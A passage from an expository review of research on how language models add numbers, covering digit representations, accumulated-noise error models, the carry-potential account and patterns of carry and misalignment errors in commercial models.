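| Hundreds | 356 | 8% |

If Llama compared noisy estimates of size, it would fail mostly on pairs that differ only in the units. Enough noise to make it confuse 121 and 171 in 3% of trials would make it get 121 and 122 wrong about 48% of the time, which is almost pure guessing. The measured error rates were nothing like this, and the model did worst when the numbers were at least a hundred apart. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't rely on a rough estimate when it compares numbers. It could still use one when it adds, since the two tasks may involve different parts of the model.

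#### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the model. They recorded its internal states for the numbers up to 2,000 and trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the state to a point on a circle where the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced:

circle(*t*) = [cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)]

For 375, the probe for the tens should point to 7, whatever the other digits are. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 numbers, tested them on the remaining 200, and counted a reading as correct only if every digit was right. From the third layer on, average accuracy was 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they wrote the numbers in base 5, accuracy was 67% and 72%. In the other bases from 2 to 14, it never exceeded 16%. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

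These digit circles differ from the circles in GPT-J. The numbers 50 and 59 have different positions on GPT-J's circle of 100 but share a position on a circle for the tens digit. Noise on a digit circle would mostly turn a digit into one of its neighbours, and 9 and 0 are neighbours. A slip from 9 to 0 in the tens place would turn 95 into 5, an error of 90. Errors like this would be good evidence that a model adds with separate digit circles.

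To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 15% of trials for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. It came close in about half of trials, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar change along a straight line that represents the number's value gave the intended result less than 1% of the time.

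The digit circles influence the answer, but they are probably not the only source of information about the number. Levy and Geva say the model may store the number in several redundant ways, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3. Yuchi and colleagues could also read a number's rough size from Mistral-7B, so the same model contains both exact digits and an approximate magnitude. A model could use the digits to compute the answer and the magnitude to check it, or the reverse.

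### Small errors that build up

The patterns above depend on where a slip occurs but not on why it happens or how often. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes an explanation for errors in long, repetitive tasks such as adding numbers with dozens of digits. Raju and Netrapalli tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which all write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

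At each step of a long addition, the model needs to attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens. Each irrelevant token moves the model's internal state slightly away from where it should be, and these shifts add up as the numbers get longer. The correct token remains the nearest one until the total shift crosses a threshold, and then the model writes a wrong token.

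#### The accuracy formula

The theory describes the largest total shift during a task as a combination of *q* independent directions. The shift in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the length *c*. The answer is right if the combined shift stays below the threshold, which happens with probability

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q* / (2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

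Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Equivalently, *a* is the probability that the squares of *q* standard normal variables add up to less than *q* / (*rc*²). The parameter *r* measures how much noise each token adds, and *q* is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens competing with the right one.

When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

*a* = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

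With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50-digit numbers and 63% for 100-digit numbers. The table compares these figures with those for a procedure that has a fixed, independent chance of slipping at each digit, chosen so that its accuracy at 100 digits is also 63%.

| Number of digits | Threshold formula | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
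| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy starts to fall immediately if slips are independent, whereas with a threshold it stays near 100% for a while and then drops sharply. Raju and Netrapalli report that independent slips fit their data poorly, but Bie and colleagues found that carry errors in several commercial models look largely like independent failures.

For very long numbers, the second argument of γ is small, so γ(*x*, *y*) is approximately *y*ˣ / *x*. Accuracy is therefore proportional to (1/*c*²) raised to the power *q*/2, which is *c*⁻*ᵠ*. When *q* is 2, doubling the length divides the accuracy by about four, as the last two rows of the table show. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but its appendix matches this derivation.

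#### Fits for addition and multiplication

Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length. One version of the addition task asked only for the sum, and the other told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair and then resolve the carries. In the multiplication task, one number was always 7,869 and the other varied in length. The last column below shows where the fitted curve falls to 50%, calculated from *r* and *q*.

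| Task | Model | *r* | *q* | Length at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0041 | 1.5 | about 20 digits |
| Addition | DeepSeek R1 | 0.0039 | 2.3 | about 19 |
| Addition with set steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0017 | 3.5 | about 27 |
| Addition with set steps | DeepSeek R1 | 0.00098 | 3.1 | about 36 |
| Addition with set steps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0022 | 0.56 | about 45 |
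| Multiplication | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 2.5 | about 8 |
| Multiplication | DeepSeek R1 | 0.017 | 5.5 | about 8 |
| Multiplication | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0079 | 4.8 | about 12 |

The formula matched the measured accuracy well in all these cases, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the assumption that a single procedure with fixed noise produces all the answers. The good fit with set steps supports this explanation, though they didn't check which methods the model used. Even with set steps, the fitted *q* of 0.56 is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

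The good fits also don't establish how the errors accumulate. The formula assumes that the small shifts are in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the length. If the shifts were unrelated, they would partly cancel and the total would grow with the square root of the length. Both versions fit the data about equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the first because its values of *q* were small enough to interpret as a few plausible wrong tokens.

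An experiment with a different prompt is better evidence that attention matters. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit came with a label for its place, such as *x*³ for the thousands. This should make it easier to attend to the right digits. The fitted *r* fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the order of the calculation and postponed all the carries to a separate step, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

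The formula explains little about GPT-J's errors on short sums. With the fitted values for plain addition, it predicts almost no errors on two-digit numbers. It also predicts only how often an answer is wrong, not which wrong digit appears. A total shift that crosses the threshold could turn 95 into 94, 85 or 25, and the formula does not distinguish between these errors.

Raju and Netrapalli argue that a badly placed shift early in a calculation keeps affecting later steps, so slips should cluster. If slips were independent and 63% of 100-digit sums were right, about 21% of the wrong answers would contain two or more slips. Under their theory, that share should be higher. They scored each answer only as right or wrong, but their data are public, so other researchers could count the wrong digits.

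## Carries decided by a continuous estimate

Language models get some carries wrong far more often than others, whereas a noisy exact algorithm makes its errors at random. A model that writes its answer from the left must decide each carry before writing the digits that produce it. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 rather than 3 only because the units carry 1 to the tens, where 4 + 5 + 1 makes 10 and carries 1 to the hundreds.

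When several columns in a row add up to 9, the first digit of the answer can depend on every column of the sum. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 633,331 + 266,667, which ChatGPT 4 is likely to answer with 900,000 if it has to answer directly. The correct answer is 899,998, because four columns in a row add up to 9 but no carry reaches them. The wrong answer is only 2 too high, although all six digits are wrong.

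### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models deal with this problem by using only the next column. Suppose a model is adding *k* numbers and the next column has the raw column sum *t*. The carry into that column can be anything from 0 to *c* = ⌊9*k*/10⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The carry out of it therefore lies between

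⌊*t*/10⌋ and ⌊(*t* + *c*)/10⌋

If the two values differ, the proposed rule picks one of them at random. For sums of two numbers, *c* is 1, so the values differ only when *t* is 9. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13 and both values are 1. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the values are 0 and 1, and the rule gives a first digit of 3 or 4 with equal probability.

To test this, Baeumel and colleagues sorted three-digit sums into groups of 100 by how the carry reaches the hundreds. An earlier version of the paper gives these results for two models that write one digit at a time:

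| Example | Tens column | Carry into the hundreds | First digit right, Mistral-7B | First digit right, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | no | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | 5, plus a carry | no | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | yes | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | 9, plus a carry | yes | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | no | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the mistakes are in the two groups where the tens add up to 9, as the rule predicts. Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, made the same kind of mistake on six-digit sums. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through a hundreds column that adds up to 9. The 70B version behaved the same way.

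Baeumel and colleagues also found a part of Gemma 2 9B that passes the carry from the tens to the hundreds. *Modular Arithmetic* had already identified a group of neurons for the tens that is active while the model prepares the hundreds digit. In 200 trials, the researchers ran sums like 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of these neurons with their activity from sums like 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry. The probability of the original first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

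These results are strong evidence that the next column matters most, but they don't show that it is the only one that matters. A rule that uses only that column must treat 246 + 155 and 256 + 142 alike, since the tens digits add up to 9 in both. If it adds a carry in 60% of such sums, it gets 60% of sums like the first right and 40% of sums like the second. Whatever the percentage, the two accuracies add up to 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so some information about the units must influence the first digit.

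The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on random sums leads to the same conclusion. The model got 98.8% of first digits right, while the rule should get about 95% right, because the tens add up to 9 in about 10% of random sums and a guess would be wrong in about half of these. Baeumel and colleagues put the rule's accuracy at 97.4%, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely.

Their main evidence that models ignore the units comes from probes. While Mistral and Gemma 2 prepared the hundreds digit, a probe could read the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time. But that digit doesn't show whether there was a carry, since 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 both give a units digit of 2 and only the first carries. A probe for whether the units add up to ten or more would be a better test.

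The rule also predicts that accuracy falls as a model adds more numbers, because more column sums leave the carry uncertain. With four numbers, the carry is uncertain when the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in 30% of cases, so random guessing would get 85% of first digits right. In the earlier version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues report 79% for Mistral, and 91% for Gemma-7B when the prompt included a solved example. However, a model that used only one column could reach 95% by always choosing the likelier carry. For example, a tens column of 27 produces a carry of 3 only if the units carry 3, which happens in about 2% of cases. The limited lookahead therefore doesn't explain the whole decline.

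### Longer chains of nines

Wang and colleagues studied carries that pass through several columns. In 35556 + 24447, a carry passes through three columns that each add up to 9 and changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6. In 35556 + 24442, the same three columns receive no carry. Mistral-7B scored 30% on sums like the first and 80% on sums like the second. These scores add up to 110%, close to the 100% expected if it could not tell the two kinds apart, so it could barely distinguish them and mostly left out the carry. Gemma-7B had the opposite bias, scoring 81% and 37%. When the carry came directly from the column immediately to the right, both models scored about 99%.

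The researchers traced these direct carries to a few attention heads in the middle layers. As the model writes each digit of the answer, these heads attend to the pair of input digits one column ahead. When the researchers stopped the two most important heads from attending to those digits, accuracy on sums with a direct carry fell from 99% to 35% in Mistral and from 99% to 1.5% in Gemma-7B. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at about 97% in both models. With the two important heads blocked, the models still added the digits in the column correctly but left out the carry.

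No single head had much influence on carries that passed through one column of 9. Copying a head's activity from a sum with a carry into a sum without one changed the probability of the carried digit by up to 50 percentage points for direct carries, but by only about 2 points for carries that passed through a 9.

### The carry potential

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation for the trouble with nines. They suggest that the model estimates the combined size of everything to the right of a column and derives the carry from this estimate. They call the quantity the carry potential and define it as

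Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

where *r*₁ is the raw column sum of the next column to the right, *r*₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is its whole part, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and 5 + 1 gives 6, the first digit of 651.

A chain of nines puts the potential very close to a whole number. The potential for the first digit is 1.0003 in 35556 + 24447 and 0.9998 in 35556 + 24442. An estimate would have to be extremely precise to fall on the correct side of 1 in both cases.

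Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate is the true potential plus random noise, and that the model rounds the result down:

*ĉ* = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Here *ĉ* is the carry the model uses and ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is their noisy quantization model, since it turns a noisy continuous quantity into a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, noise below −δ makes the carry too low and noise of at least 1 − δ makes it too high. The chance of an error is the sum of these two tails:

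*P*(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*.

If the potential is 1.96 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the carry is too high whenever the noise adds at least 0.04, or 0.8 standard deviations, which happens 21% of the time. The carry is too low only if the noise reduces the estimate by more than 0.96, or 19 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

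| Carry potential | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4.6% |
| 1.62 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.96 | 21% | 37% | 44% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows are safe as long as the noise is low. With noise of 0.25, no potential is safe. The direction of the error depends on the side of the boundary, with unneeded carries just below a whole number and missed carries just above it. (The formula breaks down near zero, where it predicts missed carries although there is no carry to miss.)

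The same formula can explain why the accuracies for Baeumel and colleagues' two groups add up to more than 100%. The potential is 1.01 for 246 + 155 and 0.98 for 256 + 142. With random units digits and noise of 0.05, a model would get about 69% of sums like the first right and 76% of sums like the second. Mistral scored 77% and 71%. The match is rough, and the 0.05 comes from a different model and task, but a strict one-column rule can't produce two accuracies that add up to more than 100%. A more direct test of the two accounts would vary the later columns while keeping the next column fixed.

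### The error curve of Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers and a token for each digit. They gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. They stopped it at its first wrong digit, so that all the digits before any digit they analysed were correct. They calculated the true carry potential at each position and plotted how often the model's digit was off by one.

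The error rate was high near 1 and 2 and low around the midpoints, such as 1.5. The formula fitted this curve well (R² = 0.80). The fitted noise grew fivefold, from about 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, while the largest possible potential grew only from about 3 to 5. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes less precise as it has to combine more digits. Raju and Netrapalli also attribute errors in long sums to imprecise attention, but in their theory errors depend on the length of the task and not on how close each carry is.

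The curve had the same shape in two other general models. The fitted noise was again about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B adding twelve-digit numbers, and about 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B adding ten-digit numbers. The fits were slightly worse, with R² around 0.7. Wen and colleagues also examined the small addition-only networks of Quirke and colleagues. A network that had not finished training showed the same error curve, and its internal states were spread continuously between digits. After full training, the states formed more isolated clusters. Networks may therefore learn an imprecise estimate on the way to an exact method.

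The fitted noise doesn't explain how many errors Qwen3-4B makes, though. If the potentials are spread evenly between whole numbers, the formula gives an average error rate of about 0.8σ, which is 4% per digit for noise of 0.05. At that rate, ten digits would all be right in about two thirds of sums, but Qwen3-4B got only 28.1% completely right. Qwen3-8B has the same fitted noise and got 56.3% right on longer numbers, close to the 61% this calculation gives for twelve digits.

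The fit counts only digits that are off by one, which could explain part of the difference. But at the fifth digit of the answer, which Wen and colleagues examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors were off by one, so the excluded errors are too few to explain all of it. The noise could also be much greater in some sums than in others, which would produce more errors far from whole numbers than a single normal distribution would.

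The shape of the curve is also less specific to a continuous estimate than it looks, because Wen and colleagues calculated the potential from the input numbers. The curve shows that errors are most common where the true potential is close to a whole number. A model that added column by column and sometimes lost a carry through a column of nines would also fail there. Bie and colleagues report many such close carry errors in commercial models and describe them without a continuous estimate.

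### Exact column sums, approximate carries

The best evidence for an approximate carry comes from a test that measures the two parts of each digit separately. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the raw column sum from Qwen3-4B's final layer and another to read the carry potential. They then calculated each digit of the answer by rounding the potential down and adding it to the column sum.

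| Column sum | Carry | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| from the probe | from the probe | 86.7% |
| from the probe | true value | 96.0% |
| true value | from the probe | 90.5% |

With the true carry, only 4% of the digits were wrong, so the model's state almost always contained a usable column sum. The carry was the weaker part, since 9.5% of the digits were wrong with the true column sum. The two kinds of error also seem to be nearly independent, because multiplying the two accuracies, 96.0% and 90.5%, gives 86.9%, almost exactly the accuracy with both probes.

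This result combines the two sides of the debate about near misses. The model behaves much like an exact adder within a column, but it seems to decide the carry from the approximate size of everything further right. Wang and colleagues' experiment with attention heads removed the carry and left the column sum intact, which supports the same division in other models.

The split resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the estimate has to be more accurate here. Under the nearest-number rule, an estimate can be off by almost 5 before the answer changes. Rounding down has no such margin, so if the potential is 1.96, an estimate of 2.00 gives the wrong carry. This may be why a model can be nearly perfect on short sums and still fail on long ones.

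Wen and colleagues also used the two readings to correct the model as it wrote. Their procedure keeps the model's digit if it agrees with the column sum and a carry that is possible within 0.1 of the estimated potential. Otherwise, it substitutes the calculated digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without the 0.1 tolerance, only 23.2% of sums were completely correct, because the procedure replaced too many correct digits near the boundaries.

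They take the improvement as evidence that the model still has the right information when it writes a wrong digit. That is true for some errors, but it is little evidence about carries in particular. A single probe trained to predict the right digit did almost as well on Qwen3-4B and better on Qwen3-8B. At the fifth digit, the procedure corrected 15% of the off-by-one errors and 25% of the others. We would expect it to correct a larger share of the off-by-one errors if it mainly repaired carries that had landed on the wrong side of a whole number.

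### Looking for the estimate inside the model

None of this proves that Qwen3-4B stores a continuous potential, so Wen and colleagues looked for one in the model's final-layer states. They reduced the states to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar states close together. The states formed ten clusters, one for each output digit, with different carries in different parts of a cluster. States with the same column sum formed a path from one cluster to the next. For example, if the column sum ended in 3, the path led from an output of 3 with no carry to 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. States with a higher carry potential were further along the path, and most errors lay between the clusters. UMAP can distort distances, but the researchers found the same order in the original 2,560 dimensions.

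They then moved some states along this path. On the path for column sums ending in 3, they subtracted the average state for 4 from the average state for 5 and added different amounts of the difference to the states of four examples.

| Carry potential | Right digit | Model's digit | Shift that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | about +0.5 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | about +0.3 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | about −0.1 |
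| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong digits took smaller shifts to change than the two right ones, which fits the idea that the model's estimate was just on the wrong side of 2.

But the experiment covers four examples, and the final layer is a poor place to distinguish an estimate of the carry from ordinary uncertainty about the answer. A final-layer state between the clusters for 4 and 5 mostly means that both digits have similar logits. Any cause of uncertainty would put it there, including a yes-or-no carry that the model had computed only weakly. Pushing the state from 4 towards 5 would also favor 5 however the model had added the numbers.

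The probe results support the same conclusion. A probe that read the carry directly was right 97% of the time, while one that read the potential gave the right carry 92% of the time after rounding down. By the final layer, the whole-number carry is easier to read than the potential it supposedly came from. This is consistent with the theory, since the model should have done the rounding by then, but the potential itself has to be found in earlier layers.

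Wen and colleagues' probes suggest looking at layer 24. The column sum and the potential both became much easier to read there, and the digit appeared in the logits only from about layer 30. The carry became readable first in the outputs of the attention layers and then in those of the MLPs. In Llama 3 8B, Yan found indicators of carries in the middle layers, before the digits of the result became readable. A much stronger test would be to shift the estimated potential at layer 24 without pushing directly towards any digit. If the theory is right, a small shift should change the carry only in sums whose potential is close to a whole number.

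### Errors that aren't wrong carries

The 48 errors at the fifth digit that were off by more than one can't come from a carry that is wrong by 1. Some of the 657 off-by-one errors may also have other causes. Wen and colleagues assume that the model adds the column correctly, so an off-by-one digit means a wrong carry. To check this, they trained a probe to read the full column sum, from 0 to 27, on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong. The probe was right 89% of the time, so the assumption holds for most errors but probably not all. The errors where the column sum seemed to be wrong were scattered rather than lying along the paths between neighbouring digits.

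The first and last digits of the answer don't follow the curve either. The last digit has no columns to its right, so it receives no carry, and any error there must have another source. Products also challenge the theory, and Bolton and colleagues have applied the carry potential to them.

Wen and colleagues stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so their counts also don't show how far off the finished answers would have been, since later digits can change too. In one of their examples, the right answer is 1,315,288,899,060 and the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions place, where the carry potential is 0.899, so an unneeded carry is plausible. If the rest had been correct, the answer would have been a million too high. But the model wrote three zeros next, which made its answer only 101,000 too high. A wrong carry can't explain the first of these zeros,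 because that column adds up to 7 and receives a carry of 1, which makes 8.

Baeumel and colleagues noticed something similar in shorter sums. When a model wrongly starts its answer to 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tends to write 400 rather than 498. They explain this as rounding to the next hundred. An unneeded carry from the units can't explain it, because that would give 408. When a model wrongly starts its answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, it tends to write 391 rather than 301. They explain this as the model reducing the numerical difference from the right answer, but losing the carry from the units would also give 391. If they are right, the approximate size of the sum influences both which carry the model gets wrong and how it continues afterwards, and some answers end up close in value to the right one even though nearly every digit is wrong.

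## Long addition in large commercial models

Outsiders can't inspect the internal states of most commercial models, so evidence about how these models add has to come from their answers. Bie and colleagues at Google collected 10,000 answers from each of several models. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other wordings did not raise accuracy much. The team ignored commas and accepted any response that contained the right number.

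Models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. Even the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code made some mistakes, because it sometimes did the sum without code or miscopied the result.

### Close carries and shifted numbers

Bie and colleagues classify a wrong answer by comparing its digits with those of the correct answer from left to right and stopping at the first wrong one. They call the answer a close carry error if that digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is one too low and that column totals 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units column totals 10, so any answer from 20 to 29 counts. In 10 + 19 = 29, it totals 9, so any answer from 30 to 39 counts. The rule ignores later digits, so it covers both 30, which is off by 1, and 39, which is off by 10.

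The other common mistake is misalignment, where the model adds as if one number were shifted too far to the left or right. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but with the first number shifted one place to the left it becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. An answer counts as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum produced by shifting one number up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

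A misaligned answer is too far off to count as a near miss. In this example, it is more than eight times too large. If the model stopped after six digits and wrote 567,900, the answer would still be 16% too low.

| Model | Errors that are close carries or misalignments | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
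| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varies in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

(The token sizes for Claude and Gemini are inferences from token counts.)

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers fit only the close carry rule, 8,081 fit only the misalignment rule and 543 fit both. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and occasionally thousands of digits long. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither rule.

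The two types of error also differ in edit distance from the right answer. For most models, errors on numbers of 40 to 80 digits formed two groups, with many carry errors a few edits away and many misaligned answers far away.

### How many carry errors would be close by chance?

If a model dropped and invented carries at random, some of its wrong answers would still be close to the correct sum. Bie and colleagues don't give this baseline, so the following figures come from a separate calculation.

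In a long sum of random digits, a column receives a carry about half the time. Its two digits add to 9 with a probability of 10%, and to 8 or 10 with a probability of 9% each. The column total is 10 if the digits add to 10 with no incoming carry, or to 9 with one, which has a probability of (9% + 10%) / 2 = 9.5%. By the same reasoning, the total is 9 in another 9.5% of columns. Together these are 19% of columns, which agrees with Bie and colleagues' figure of about 20%.

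Half of all columns carry, so totals of 10 make up 19% of the columns where a model could drop a carry, and totals of 9 make up 19% of those where it could invent one. If carry slips did not depend on the column total, only about 19% of them would fall on a close carry.

Under Bie and colleagues' rule, the share would be slightly lower or higher than this, depending on whether a wrong carry affects later carries. In school addition, a wrong carry can change the carry out of the next column too. The first wrong digit is then always next to a column total of 9 or 10, which raises the share to 27%. If each carry is computed separately, the share is about 17%, because a dropped carry sometimes turns a 0 into a 9, which is not an error of one.

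Other kinds of mistakes would not produce many close carry errors either. If a model replaced one digit of the answer with a different random digit, about 2% of its errors would meet the rule. If it got a column total wrong by one and then added correctly, about 18% of its errors would meet the rule.

More than half of Claude Opus 4.1's errors are close carries, far above all these baselines. Even if all its other errors were also carry slips, close carries would still make up more than half of its carry slips. A noisy exact algorithm that drops and invents carries at random can't explain this, so the slips must depend on the column total.

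For the other models, the evidence comes from heat maps, which show how often each size of error in the first wrong digit occurred with each total in the column to its right. Bie and colleagues report that the two combinations that define a close carry were much more frequent than any other. Random slips would also make close carries the most common, but only narrowly, since a total of 11 would account for 17% of dropped carries, almost as many as a total of 10. A peak that stands out clearly from its neighbours is therefore evidence that carries fail mainly near the boundary, though passing carries along, as in school addition, would also raise the peak somewhat.

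This pattern fits a continuous estimate of the carry well, because close carries in sums of two numbers are the places where the carry potential is between 0.9 and 1.1. It fits a strict one-column lookahead less well. Under that rule, the model has to guess only when the raw column sum is 9, which is true of about 53% of close carries. In the others, the raw sum is 8 or 10, and that column alone determines the carry. Bie and colleagues pool the two groups, but separating the answers by group could show whether the errors occur in both.

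### Does each close carry fail independently?

Bie and colleagues suggest a very simple description of these errors, in which the model writes the answer from left to right and makes no mistakes until it reaches a close carry, where it fails with probability *p*. If it succeeds, it has the same chance of failing at the next one. The probability of a right answer for a sum with *n* close carries is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

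They tested this on sums that had exactly 15 close carries and were typically about 75 digits long. They left out sums with other kinds of error and chose *p* for each model to match its error rate on the rest. If a model got half of these sums right, for example, *p* would be about 4.5%. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first failure. Under the description, the probability of *i* successes followed by a failure is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ, so in this example 4.5% of sums would fail at the first close carry and 2.4% at the fifteenth.

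The measured distributions were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was at the end of the answer, where several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry. Bie and colleagues relate this to a general rise in accuracy for the lowest digits. One possible reason is that, on average, only about four columns remain to the right of the last close carry, so the model has less to take into account.

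This seems to contradict Raju and Netrapalli, whose data did not fit a model of independent slips at a constant rate. If *p* is the same at every length, Bie and colleagues' description is nearly equivalent to that model. About 19% of columns are close carries, so average accuracy on random sums of *d* digits is roughly (1 − 0.19*p*)ᵈ, which corresponds to a constant error rate of 0.19*p* per digit.

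Both results can hold if *p* rises with the length of the numbers. Bie and colleagues' test uses sums of similar length. It shows that the failure rate is about the same at each close carry within a sum, but not that 25-digit and 75-digit sums have the same rate. Raju and Netrapalli compare different lengths. With the illustrative values used earlier, the accumulated-noise formula gives an accuracy of 98% at 50 digits and 63% at 100. If close carries caused all the errors, *p* would be about 0.2% in the shorter sums and 2.4% in the longer ones. A model could therefore fail independently at each close carry and still be about twelve times as likely to fail at each one in the longer sums. Fitting *p* separately at each length would test this.

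Raju and Netrapalli also expect slips to cluster within a sum. Bie and colleagues' test stops at the first failure, so it can't detect slips that cluster after that point. But its results limit how much sums of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the sums were immune to error and the other half failed at each close carry 20% of the time. Overall accuracy would still be about 52%, but failures at the first close carry would be 23 times as common as failures at the fifteenth. If all sums failed at one fixed rate that gave the same accuracy, they would be only about twice as common. A 23-fold difference would be obvious in the measured distributions.

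The two teams also count different errors. Raju and Netrapalli count every wrong answer, whereas Bie and colleagues' test leaves out misalignments unless they also meet the close carry rule. This difference may help explain why the accumulated-noise formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition but worked when the prompt set out the steps. Most of that model's errors in Bie and colleagues' test were misalignments, and the prompt's steps included pairing the digits before adding them, which should make misalignment less likely. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, that the model uses different methods at different lengths, is compatible with this one.

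Whether a close carry fails could depend entirely on the digits around it. The model would then make the same mistake on every attempt at a given sum, even though its failures would look independent across random sums. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on a set of sums and products of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. A model that is right half the time should solve practically every problem within 32 attempts if its errors are random on each attempt, but no more than half if it always fails on the same problems. Some of the arithmetic errors are therefore probably persistent, though the experiment also included products and numbers in base 7, so it provides little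 evidence about long decimal addition in particular.

### Shifts that follow the tokens

The size of a misalignment matches the way a model splits numbers into tokens. Models with one digit per token usually shifted a number by one place, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 usually shifted it by three. In both cases, the model is one token out of step. (The shifts nearly always made the first number too large relative to the second, except in GPT-5. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to write the longer number first.)

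GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. A 60-digit number splits into 20 full groups of three, while a 61-digit number has one digit left over at the end. Bie and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each model's misalignment rate at different lengths and found a clear wave with a period of three in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but none in the models with single-digit tokens.

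The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, though, so longer tokens are not necessarily worse. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help the model track its position in the number, and that the harm comes from mixing tokens of different lengths.

### Token boundaries in GPT-3.5

Singh and Strouse had already linked tokens to errors in 2024, when they found that GPT-3.5 usually got the fourth digit wrong if the answer had one more digit than the numbers being added. That digit was off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but the errors otherwise looked random.

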